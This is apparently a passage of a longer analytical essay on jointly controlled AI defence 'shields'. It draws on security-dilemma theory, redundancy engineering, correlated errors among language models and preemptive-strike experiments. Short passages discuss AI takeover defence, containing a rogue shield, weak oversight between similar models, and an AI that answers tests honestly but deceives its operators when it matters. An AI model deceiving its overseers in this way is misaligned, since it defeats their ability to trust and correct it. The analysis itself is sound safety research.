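Joint release also covers only the first deployment. If A later developed faster interceptors, or found a way to blind B's sensors, a new window would open and last until B caught up. If the technology advanced quickly, such windows might be open much of the time unless the controllers also agreed to upgrade together.

### Reassurance and what it costs

Glaser was more hopeful than Butterfield. In *Realists as Optimists* (1994) he argued that states seeking security often do better by cooperating than by competing. He described three ways for a government to show that it isn't greedy: agree to limits on arms, choose defensive forces, or hold fewer forces than it thinks it needs. Statements alone would not show this, because an aggressor can make the same ones.

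Andrew Kydd developed the idea of a costly signal in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). It is a gesture that a peaceful government is willing to make and an aggressive one is not. Suppose B scraps its long-range interceptors and loses 1 in protection, but A relaxes in return, which is worth 2 to B. A peaceful B gains 1. An aggressive B would also give up an attack worth 4 to it, so it would lose 3 and would keep the interceptors. If B scraps them, A therefore has evidence that B is peaceful.

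If B scrapped only a twentieth of them and A still relaxed just as much, an aggressive B would give up 0.25 and gain 2, so A should ignore such a small gesture. But a large gesture could be fatal to B if A turned out to be the aggressor. Jervis had suggested breaking a big exchange into many small ones, so that each side could see whether the other had kept its part of the deal before risking more. Kydd's main case was the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev made a series of concessions, including large cuts in Soviet conventional forces, that a Soviet leader planning to attack Western Europe would have been unlikely to make.

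Rivals can also reassure each other by treaty. At the Washington Naval Conference in 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Neither could then easily attack the other's home territory, but the Philippines, which the United States controlled, remained open to a Japanese attack. This is an awkward precedent for defences meant to protect everyone, because the two powers made each other safer partly by leaving a third place less protected. The arrangement also depended on both governments being content with what they had, and Japan's government was no longer content by 1941.

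Shields face a harder version of this trade-off. B would reassure A most by scrapping its power to disable A, but B needs that power if A goes rogue. B might instead give up speed, by storing its interceptors a week away from readiness, or sole command, by fitting them with locks that only B and C can open together. With the locks in place, A would no longer have to fear a sudden decision by B's government alone. A would still have to fear B and C acting together, and no gesture can remove that fear without also removing the check on A.

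### Whether anyone can measure the balance

All this assumes that somebody can tell whether attack or defence has the advantage. Jack Levy, in *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984), found that scholars used "offensive/defensive balance" to mean several different things, including the ease of taking territory, the characteristics of weapons, the relative cost of attack and defence, and the incentive to strike first. An advantage in one of these senses need not be an advantage in another, and he concluded that the concept was too vague to be useful in theory. For shields, the incentive to strike first seems the most important, because an attack on B's sensors could succeed in minutes without giving A the means to take any territory.

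In *War and the Engineers* (2005), Keir Lieber examined railways, artillery and small arms, tanks and nuclear weapons, and found that the balance of technology did little to explain when states went to war. He later disputed the view, which Jervis shared, that Germany's leaders in 1914 expected a short and easy war. If Lieber is right, 1914, a favourite example of the theory, is a much weaker one, and controllers' political aims may matter more than the design of their interceptors.

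Jervis's own article gives reasons to be cautious about applying his categories. Leaders misjudged the balance between offence and defence before both world wars, and he could not say which of the two the weapons of the 1970s favoured. He placed Europe just before the First World War in his most dangerous world based on what its leaders believed, but in his safest based on what their weapons could do. Yet he also wrote that for most of the period from 1871 to 1914 nobody could have told offensive forces from defensive ones. If a specialist had this much trouble with a war that had ended sixty years earlier, governments will probably struggle to classify shields that have never been used in war.

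The theory still helps a designer who can't measure the overall balance. For instance, burying interceptors makes them harder to destroy in a surprise attack, whatever the balance is.

In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) asked whether AI systems that follow their operators' intentions could stop a hostile AI capable of taking over. They judged that attack currently has a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in computer security, while the balance in physical defence depends on the circumstances. They called these estimates speculative, and they compared defenders with a hostile AI rather than with other defenders.

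Two of their points still apply. They argued that strength in other domains won't save a defender if an attacker can win in any single domain that is enough for a takeover. A shield with buried interceptors but poor computer security might therefore belong in the most dangerous of Jervis's worlds, because an enemy could disable it by hacking.

They also considered cases in which the people running the defences consider an AI dangerous but its owner does not. Police could act only if the AI broke a law within their territory, and an army's action abroad might be seen as an act of war. B's government would face these limits if it decided that A's shield had gone rogue while A's government insisted that it was working normally.

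## Reliability theory on what redundancy adds and what it costs

Even controllers that trusted one another would have to deal with mistakes, because sensors and software sometimes fail. Engineers usually handle failures through redundancy, which means giving a system spare parts that can take over from failed ones. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces the modern form of the idea to John von Neumann, who in 1956 was working out how to build a computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority answer, which could make the whole system more reliable than any of its parts.

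### How many shields must agree

In this invented example, three shields each miss 10% of attacks and strike falsely at 1% of harmless events, and their errors are statistically independent. Their combined performance depends on how many of them must detect an attack before any of them acts. The last column applies the rates to a year with 10 attacks and 10,000 harmless events.

| Rule | Attacks missed | False strikes | Expected in a year |
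|---|---|---|---|
| One shield alone | 10% | 1% | 1 missed attack, 100 false strikes |
| Any one of three may act | 0.1% | about 3% | 0.01 missed attacks, 297 false strikes |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | about 0.03% | 0.28 missed attacks, 3 false strikes |
| All three must agree | 27.1% | 0.0001% | 2.7 missed attacks, 0.01 false strikes |

If three systems err independently, each might miss an attack with probability 0.1 and leave a harmless event alone with probability 0.99. When any one system may act alone, an attack gets through only if all three miss it, which has probability 0.1³ = 0.001. All three leave a harmless event alone with probability 0.99³, so about 3% of harmless events trigger a response. When two systems must agree before acting, an attack gets through if at least two miss it, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

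Requiring two shields to agree before acting leads to fewer missed attacks and fewer false strikes than relying on a single shield. Beyond that, designers can reduce one error only by increasing the other. Letting any one shield act would stop about 0.27 more attacks a year than requiring two to agree, but would cause about 294 more false strikes. That is worthwhile only if a missed attack is at least roughly 1,100 times as bad as a false strike. It may be if the attack is an engineered virus and the false strike burns a delivery drone, but it probably isn't if the false strike hits another government's shield and starts a war. There is therefore a case for letting any shield act alone against an unidentified drone but requiring two to agree before anyone strikes a shield.

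By default, any one of several separately controlled shields can act alone, because nobody can stop A's government from firing its own interceptors. A rule that two must agree would require the controllers to fit locks that none of them could open alone.

A rogue shield can also abuse its vote. If two of the three shields must agree and A always votes to strike, a mistake by either B or C causes a false strike, and the false-strike rate rises from 0.03% to about 2%. If A never votes to strike, B and C must both detect an attack, and the system misses 19% of attacks. Requiring all three to agree would give each controller a veto, which B's government could use to protect a weapons programme in its own laboratory.

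### Causes that the shields share

Now suppose that a tenth of each shield's misses come from a cause common to all three, such as a flaw in a sensor chip that they all use. That cause alone lets 1% of attacks past every shield. Each shield also independently misses about 9% of attacks, and all three miss the same attack this way about 0.07% of the time (0.09³). If any one shield may act alone, the three together miss about 1.1% of attacks, compared with 0.1% when all their errors were independent. Adding a hundred more shields with the same chip could not bring this below 1%, but halving the shared misses would reduce it to about 0.6% without adding any.

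Shared causes also make voting less effective at preventing false strikes. If a tenth of each shield's false strikes have a common cause, requiring two shields to agree still allows about 12 false strikes a year instead of 3.

Downer gave several cases from aviation and spaceflight. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket produced a number too large for it to handle, shut down and passed control to its backup. The backup was identical, so it shut down a few milliseconds later, and the rocket broke up. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean, though the crew later restarted them. The industry had thought the failure of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault.

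Engineers are tempted to multiply small probabilities because they can't measure very rare failures directly. American regulators want safety-critical parts of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, which is about 114,000 years. Nobody can run a test that long, so engineers test each part for a shorter time and multiply the failure probabilities. The result depends on how independently the parts fail, and measuring that would take the same impossibly long test. Aircraft regulators can at least require new designs to resemble old ones with long safety records. Shields would have no such record, so a claim that three of them together miss only one attack in a thousand would rest almost entirely on the multiplication.

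### An opponent who looks for the flaw

The figure of 1.1% assumes that attackers don't know which attacks get past all three shields. An attacker who did know would use only those and get through every time. In *A Rubicon*, an essay on computer security, Geer argued that spare copies help when machines wear out or fail at random, but add to the risk against an intelligent opponent because every copy has the same weakness, as with the self-driving cars that share one software flaw. He also cited research suggesting that attackers find holes faster in code they already know, which counts against building shields from widely used components.

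His remedy was to do the same job with different mechanisms that share no way of failing. He therefore wanted to preserve manual and disconnected systems, even at some loss of efficiency. American nuclear forces follow a similar principle. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, distinguished identical spare units from units that do the same job in different ways, and gave bombers, submarine missiles and land-based missiles as an example of the second kind.

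Shields could differ in what they measure as well as in their code. A might track machines by radar, B might sample the air and C might keep inspectors on the ground. But Downer pointed out that a storm or heavy buffeting can upset instruments that measure quite different things, and that designers with similar training tend to arrive at similar designs. He reported that differently designed spares fail together less often than identical ones, but more often than they would if their failures were independent. Variety may also slow mutual checking, since C's inspectors could hardly confirm a radar track in the few minutes before an interceptor arrives.

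### When an extra shield adds danger

The additional shields considered so far have at worst been useless, but Downer gave a simple example in which an additional part makes a system less safe. Imagine an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster is 2.8%. With four, the chance that all of them fail is close to zero, but there are twice as many engines that could explode, and the chance of disaster rises to 3.9%. Boeing used the same reasoning, with very different probabilities, to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines.

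A rogue shield is like the exploding engine, because each added shield lowers the chance that an attack gets past all of them but raises the chance that at least one goes rogue. But the comparison leaves out that shields can check one another. On the earlier figures for strength, two equal shields can't stop each other, but any two of four can stop a third. With Downer's probabilities, four shields become safer than two once the others can contain about three in ten rogue shields. The case for many shields therefore depends on how reliably they can contain a rogue, and on whether trying to contain it causes new accidents.

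### False alarms among the watchers

Those attempts begin with one shield watching another. If each shield watches every other, three shields have six watching relations and *n* shields have *n*(*n* − 1), which is 20 for five shields and 90 for ten.

Suppose that in each relation there is a 1% chance per year that the watcher's software wrongly classifies the other shield as rogue. The chance of at least one such error in the system is about 6% a year for three shields, 18% for five (1 − 0.99²⁰) and 60% for ten (1 − 0.99⁹⁰). These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows the real error rate and the calculation assumes that errors in different relations are statistically independent.

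If the errors were not independent, false accusations might occur in fewer years but be more dangerous. Suppose A installs a software update that makes its interceptors move strangely, and every watcher misreads the movement. With five shields, if all errors happened this way, a false accusation would occur in about 5% of years, but all four of A's neighbours would make it at once. Together they would be strong enough to destroy A, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

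Requiring two accusers reduces the risk of acting on a false accusation if the watchers' errors are independent. The chance that two watchers wrongly accuse the same shield within a year is then about 0.3% with five shields and 3.4% with ten. But waiting for a second accuser gives a shield that really has gone rogue more time to act, and it doesn't protect against the misleading update.

An engineer's blog post, Brooker (2019), lists four conditions that redundancy must meet to be worth having. The added complexity must not do more harm than the spares do good, the system must be able to run with parts missing, it must reliably detect which parts are healthy, and it must be able to return to full strength. Mutual watching is an attempt to meet the third condition, but the watchers can also fail. The fourth may be hard to meet too, because if B and C destroyed A's shield by mistake, A's government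 would be unlikely to trust them enough to rebuild it to the same design.

Frequent false alarms also teach people to ignore real ones. In 1989 a British Midland airliner crashed after its pilots shut down the healthy engine instead of the failing one. Downer noted that the pilots had disregarded the vibration gauges that showed the mistake, because such gauges had a reputation for being unreliable.

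### Reaching agreement when one party lies

A rogue shield's controller can also stop the others from agreeing by telling them different things. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper on reliable computers, Lamport, Shostak and Pease worked out how many members a group needs to cope with this. They imagined generals camped around a city who must agree by messenger whether to attack, although some may be traitors. One application they had in mind was a missile defence with several computing sites.

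Suppose A reports on the laboratory to B and C. Honest shields must act on the same report, and if A is honest, it must be the report that A sent. C receives "weapon" from A, but B tells C that A's report to B was "vaccine". C cannot tell whether B is lying or A sent two different reports. Since A may be honest, C has to accept "weapon". By the same reasoning, if B did receive "vaccine" from A, it has to accept "vaccine". So if A is the liar, the two honest shields act on opposite reports.

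A fourth shield, D, solves the problem. B, C and D send one another the reports they received from A, and each takes the majority. If A sent false or conflicting reports, the other three still hold the same list and reach the same result. If B passes on a false report, C and D each have two true copies of A's report and one false one. Lamport and colleagues proved that a group with *f* faulty members needs at least 3*f* + 1 members, which means four for one faulty member, seven for two and ten for three.

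Unforgeable signatures that anyone can check remove this requirement. B and C can show each other the two contradictory reports that A signed, and so learn that A is the liar. Three shields are enough to expose one liar, and the method works with any number of liars.

By the earlier arithmetic about strength, B and C together can overpower an equally strong A, but without signatures A might stop them from acting together by sending them conflicting messages. Since digital signatures are now routine, this problem looks easier to solve than most in this subject. Controllers would have to guard their signing keys well, because anyone who stole A's key could make an honest A look guilty.

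Even with signatures, agreement takes time, because coping with *f* liars can require reports to pass through *f* + 1 stages. The last stage alone can involve 6 messages for four members with one liar, 120 for seven with two and 3,024 for ten with three. The members must also have synchronised clocks and a limit on how long messages take, or they can't tell a late message from one that nobody sent. An attacker could exploit this by jamming communications just before a strike.

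The methods also do not establish what is true. Lamport and colleagues stressed that a faulty sensor can supply nonsense, and that their procedure can only ensure that every honest member uses the same nonsense. If A signs one false report about the laboratory and sends it to everyone, B and C will agree about what A claimed, but they will still need their own evidence about the laboratory. The theory assumes that honest members follow the procedure, but C's government might agree that A is rogue and still refuse to fight.

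### Sagan's warning about extra guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that additional guards could make the sites less secure through common-mode error, shirking and overcompensation.

Common-mode error is another name for common-cause failure, and here the cause is an insider. Each new guard is one more person who might be working for the terrorists, and one insider could be enough to let them in. For shields, the equivalent is a controller that turns rogue or a hacker who captures a shield.

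Shirking happens when people take less care because they expect others to do the job. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspected that this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed it, yet it crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. A shield's controller might shirk, even though its software would not. C's government could save money by letting its sensors age because A and B cover the same region, and A and B could be doing the same. Shepperd (1993), in *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, attributed shirking to people seeing no value in contributing, seeing no link between their own effort and a good result, or finding that contributing demanded too much of them. All of these could apply to a government paying for the third set of sensors over the same laboratory.

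Overcompensation means using up the added safety by taking more risks. A government protected by three shields might license more laboratories to work on dangerous pathogens. A controller might also let its shield fire on weaker evidence, expecting the others to catch its mistakes.

### What the replies and the simulation add

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect one another but noted that there were no public data on how strongly. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are completely ineffective. Bunn tried other assumptions. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds, treating their successes as independent.

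| What each additional guard does to everyone's effectiveness | 1 guard | 3 guards | 5 guards | 6 guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 15 percentage points (Sagan) | 75% | 83% | 56% | 0% |
| Multiplies it by 0.85 (Bunn) | 75% | 90% | 92% | 91% |
| Multiplies it by 0.95 (Bunn) | 75% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Starts at 10% and multiplies it by 1.2 (Bunn) | 10% | 37% | 69% | 82% |

Bunn thought multiplication more plausible than subtraction, because many sites employ large guard forces and the people who run them evidently don't believe six guards are useless. His last row reflects the possibility that guards do better in larger groups. Some American guards told interviewers they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. Similarly, C's government may be more willing to resist A when it has several partners.

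Bunn also noted that a larger force can contain a traitor more easily. One traitor among five guards could be disastrous, but one among twenty probably wouldn't decide the fight, and a larger force has enough people to require two at every critical task. To settle the matter, he recommended collecting data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into real sites. Controllers could run such exercises on shields too, but the shields would have to distinguish a mock attack from a real one every time.

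Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, was closer to Sagan. He argued that technically independent parts may be socially coupled. His example was two American fighter pilots who were supposed to identify targets separately but shot down two of their own side's helicopters in 1994. Similarly, B and C might have separate sensors and still make the same mistake if each was inclined to accept the other's identification. Carroll added that real operations always drift from the design's assumptions.

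*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation, and the results supported two of them. The basic model starts with eight guards where ten are needed, and officials hire more whenever security seems too low. With nothing else in the model, security rises to the desired level and stays there.

Ghaffarzadegan then added the risk of insiders. In an early version of the study, he assumed that managers could properly supervise ten guards, and that the chance of infiltration rose twentyfold once the force exceeded that number by a fifth. Security improved at first but fell before reaching the desired level. Officials responded by hiring more guards, which let in more infiltrators, until the budget ran out.

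Shirking alone wasted guards without causing a lasting fall in security, but it worsened the insider problem because officials hired more people to compensate. This result depends on the assumption that effectiveness never falls below 55%, however large the force. On his figures, about 17 guards eventually do the work of 10, whereas under Sagan's subtraction any force of more than five would provide no security.

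Overcompensation was the one mechanism the results did not support, and it did not cause a backfire by itself. In the simulation, officials opened additional risky facilities when security seemed good and used them less when it seemed poor, which slightly reduced the effect of infiltration. But the expansion kept using up the safety margin, so the system eventually became vulnerable to infiltration whether the terrorists started out strong or weak.

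The simulation contains no data on real guards, so it shows that these mechanisms could produce a backfire under the assumed curves, but not that they have done so at any real site. Ghaffarzadegan also reported that another commentator, Apostolakis, doubted that guards count as redundant when one guard can't necessarily do the whole job. The same distinction matters for shields. One shield may be able to stop a drone attack alone, which would make the others true spares for that purpose. But if stopping a rogue shield of equal strength takes two others, a set of three has no spares, and a fault in either B or C leaves A unchecked.

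In the simulation, security recovered when officials increased both the number of guards and their own capacity to supervise them. For shields, this would mean adding inspectors and software audits with every new system. A nuclear site's managers can order this, but A, B and C would each have to let the others' inspectors in.

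## Experiments on whether separately built systems fail separately

How much an extra shield adds depends on how often the shields fail on the same event. Software engineers have measured how often separately written programs fail together, and the best-known experiment used a missile defence program. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), studied a method in which separate teams write the same program and the system accepts the majority answer. The method can be expected to give very high reliability only if the programs fail independently.

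### Twenty-seven programs for one launch decision

Students wrote nine programs at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, all to the same specification. Each program read simulated radar echoes, checked them against fifteen conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Before accepting a program, they ran it on 200 random cases, with a different set for each so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

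They then ran every program on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests. They estimated that a real system would take about twenty years to encounter a million events of this kind.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent.

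| Programs that failed on the same case | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

The overlap in failures varied greatly between pairs of programs. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one California program failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would probably not have failed on the same case even once. Another California program failed 260 times, but never on the same case as any Virginia program. Someone buying two programs could not have known in advance how much their failures would overlap.

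Voting still helped a good deal. The average program failed on about 700 cases in a million, while a majority of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the majority would have failed on about 1. No more than eight programs failed on any one case, so a majority vote among all 27 would have been right every time.

Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results was wrong. Only one of those results was the launch decision, so these failures can't be sorted into missed attacks and false strikes.

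### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students objected that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise, in which the problem was small, the testing was inadequate and the students followed no common development standards. In their own study of six programs, they had removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and found only one identical pair among them.

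Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA team had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different mistakes, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

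The reply is convincing on the main point, because a later study led by NASA, the American space agency, also found that failures were not independent. It tested 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to the one used at UCLA, and one of the critics was on the team. The average program failed on 0.6% of cases, and a majority vote among three programs failed on 0.02%.

The criticism about scale is harder to dismiss. Students wrote the programs in the 1986 experiment, which were at most about a thousand lines long. Knight and Leveson accepted that their result might not extend to other programs. They concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that the method was useless. More testing can't justify that assumption for life-critical software any more than it can for airliner parts, as Butler and Finelli argued in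 *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

### Why people who never met make the same mistakes

One of the fifteen conditions required the programs to tell whether three points lay on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle the points form, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student checked for only one of these angles. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever the second program failed, so did the first. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

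Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically why this matters. For each input, imagine the share of all possible programmers whose programs would get it wrong, and call this the input's difficulty. If two programmers are chosen at random and work separately,

chance that both programs fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

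The first term is the chance we would expect if failures were independent. The second measures how much difficulty varies across inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose all programmers handle 99% of inputs correctly, and a tenth of them get the remaining 1% wrong. A program then fails on one input in a thousand on average. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on an average of one input in a million. Instead, they fail together on one in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1), a hundred times as often, even though the programmers never spoke and their programs share no components.

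The same thing could happen to shields. An engineered virus that closely resembles a common vaccine strain might be hard for any software to classify. A's and B's shields could both miss it even if the two governments shared no suppliers.

Eckhardt and Lee worked through a larger example in which a program fails on average on two in 10,000 inputs. A vote among five programs reduced failures about a hundredfold, but would have reduced them more than 100,000-fold if the programs had failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion took seventeen programs, when five would have been enough with independent failures. Eckhardt and Lee had to assume how difficulty was distributed across inputs, because nobody had measured it.

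Voting can do harm on the hardest inputs. If 60% of programmers get an input wrong, a majority vote of three programs fails on it about 65% of the time, and a vote of five about 68%. Letting any one shield act alone avoids this problem but, as usual, increases false strikes.

### Choosing methods with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs deliberately developed with different methods, and showed that this lowers the chance of their failing together. Each input has a separate difficulty for each method, and the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which measures whether the same inputs are hard for both. The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. In principle, the two programs can then fail together less often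 than if they failed independently.

As an invented example, suppose half of all attacking drones fly low and half fly high. A radar shield misses 18% of the low ones, because the ground clutters its signal, and 2% of the high ones. A camera shield misses 2% of the low ones and 18% of the high ones, because of cloud. Each misses 10% overall. Assume that within each height group, the two shields miss drones independently.

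| Pair of shields | Both miss a low drone | Both miss a high drone | Both miss, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radar shields | 3.24% | 0.04% | 1.64% |
| One radar, one camera | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| What independence predicts | | | 1% |

The mixed pair also gives an attacker less to exploit. An attacker who knew the weakness of two radar shields would always fly low and get through at twice the average rate, but neither height is better against the mixed pair.

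Such a negative relationship is harder to produce on purpose, because designers have to know where each method is weak. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, reviewed industrial practice and found no reports of software design faults causing catastrophic failures in safety-critical systems that used diverse programs. They considered this weak evidence because companies had published little data.

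They also described how Airbus and Boeing disagreed about diverse software. Airbus used it in its A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and systems engineers, which helps catch mistakes in the requirements. The shields' controllers would face a similar choice. If their engineers never talk, they may not notice that all three shields were designed without some kind of attack in mind, but if they talk often, their designs may become similar.

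### Whether different AI models make different mistakes

Writing several versions of a program used to cost several times as much as writing one. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs cheap enough that people have started generating many versions from one specification. Future shields would probably use AI models to classify what their sensors detect. Three governments could easily buy three different models, so it matters whether the models' errors differ.

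*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard run by Stanford University. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% at random.

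These percentages can't go directly into the earlier arithmetic. They measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail, whereas Knight and Leveson measured how often programs failed on the same case. Random guessing is also a low baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer would count as sharing an error.

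More accurate models had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for whether the models came from the same company. On Helm, sharing a company raised agreement on errors by about 2 percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 13 points more than two average ones. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company and sharing an underlying design each added about 7 points, and high accuracy added about 5.

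A buyer may also be unable to tell what two models have in common. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

Their simulation of a job market is closer to the problem of overlapping shields. They used 20 models to rate 60 résumés against job descriptions, and assumed that each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰), but when each employer used a different model, about 20% got none. An applicant whom every employer overlooks is like an attack that every shield misses, although some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the job.

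In another part of the simulation, employers using each company's latest model hired better applicants than employers choosing models at random, even though the latest models made more similar errors, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. The results therefore don't imply that a government should choose a worse model just to be different.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure:

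similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. For instance, two models each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on about 81% by chance, so if they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is about 0.5. A score of 0 means they are no more alike than independent models, and the maximum is 1. The measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

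Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with other developers' models in its group. On two sets of difficult questions, the more accurate models were more alike. The cause remains unclear. Eckhardt and Lee's theory would suggest that hard questions are responsible, but similarity rose only slightly with difficulty. Both studies used models from around 2024 or earlier and multiple-choice questions, which are very different from radar tracks. If the trend has continued, the much stronger models of 2026 share even more errors.

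### Watchers that share the errors of the watched

Similar models may also be poor at checking one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were correct, without giving them the right answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

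A's and B's software could both mistake a vaccine laboratory for a weapons plant, in which case B would approve A's strike on it.

That would be an honest mistake, as were the errors in all these studies. The students had no reason to hide a fault, and the models were not competing with one another. A's government, by contrast, might program its shield to ignore A's own illegal attacks. B's engineers would have good reason to detect those attacks, so rivalry could make the two systems less likely to share this blind spot.

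Deception is also harder to measure than error. A saboteur could make a shield's software fail only on one rare signal, which a million random tests might never include. An AI model that deceived its operators could likewise answer ordinary test questions correctly and give false answers only when it mattered.

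## Experiments on striking first out of fear

Even if A's and B's software made no mistakes, either government might still strike because it expected the other to. In the stag-hunt version of their problem, B does better to strike if it thinks the chance that A will attack is above a certain limit. We can calculate that limit from theory, but we need experiments to learn how often people act as if they have passed it. Psychologists and economists have studied this with games in which a player can pay to disable another player who might do the same.

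*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) reports one of the simplest of these experiments. Two strangers each have 1,500 yen and a button on a computer screen. If neither presses within 60 seconds, both keep all their money. If one presses, that player pays 100 yen, and the other player, whose button then stops working, loses 1,000. Pressing never earns money, so the only financial reason to press is to keep the other player from pressing first.

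Half of the 32 players pressed the button. Some might have done so out of spite, since a successful strike leaves the attacker with 1,400 yen and the victim with 500. To separate spite from fear, Simunovic and colleagues ran a control in which only one player of each pair could press. That player had nothing to fear, and only one in 26 pressed.

The same team repeated the two-button game with 176 students in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017). This time each player had 1,000 yen and a victim lost 500, while pressing still cost 100. Only 19% pressed. Afterwards, 157 of the 176 said they would be happier if both held back than if they struck successfully. Only five of the 34 who pressed preferred the successful strike. Those who pressed also reported worrying more that their partner would press first, though they may have been justifying what they had just done.

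### How much suspicion makes a strike worthwhile

In her thesis, Simunovic, in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, wrote that players struck even though they had no reasonable expectation that the other would want to. The payoffs suggest that the players were more reasonable than this. Let *p* be the chance that the other player presses, and suppose that when both press, each is equally likely to be first. In the 2013 game, the average payoffs in yen are:

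holding back = 1,500 − 1,000*p*

pressing = 1,400 − 450*p*

Pressing pays better once *p* is above about 18%. Half the players pressed, so a player would have averaged 1,175 yen by pressing and 1,000 by holding back. The players' fear was justified because so many of them acted on it.

In the 2017 game the limit was 33%, well above the 19% who pressed, so holding back paid about 903 yen on average and pressing about 861. This fits Jervis's argument that people can risk waiting if a surprise attack would harm them less. The evidence is weak, though, because the two experiments also differed in other ways, such as the time limit. The 2013 result is also imprecise, because with 32 players the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. A second experiment that year, with 132 players, found about 30%.

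These rates are for individuals, and a pair stays at peace only if both players hold back. If players decide independently, at least one presses in about 35% of pairs when 19% of players press, and in 75% of pairs when half do.

The control suggests that B could remove A's fear by giving up every weapon that can reach A. The 2017 article raises the same possibility about Japan, whose constitution restricts its use of military force. But a player in the control gained nothing by pressing, whereas a government might gain territory by attacking a disarmed neighbour.

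Belonging to different groups made little difference. Before the 2017 game, the researchers divided the students into two groups according to whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. 19% pressed against members of their own group, and 19% against the other group. In the second 2013 experiment, the figures were 29% and 32%. These artificial groups had no past wars to remember, and the 2017 article suggests that aggression between real groups depends on such memories. Governments with a history of conflict may therefore be more likely to strike first than these students were.

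Boehm, Rusch and Guererk (2016), in *What makes people go to war?*, tested whether people attack another group to protect their own. They found that this motive led people to strike first as well as to retaliate, but only when the other group posed a potential threat. When the researchers removed the threat, the groups were completely peaceful. As in the button game, most of the aggression seems to have been a response to what the other side could do.

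### Weapons, balance and secrecy

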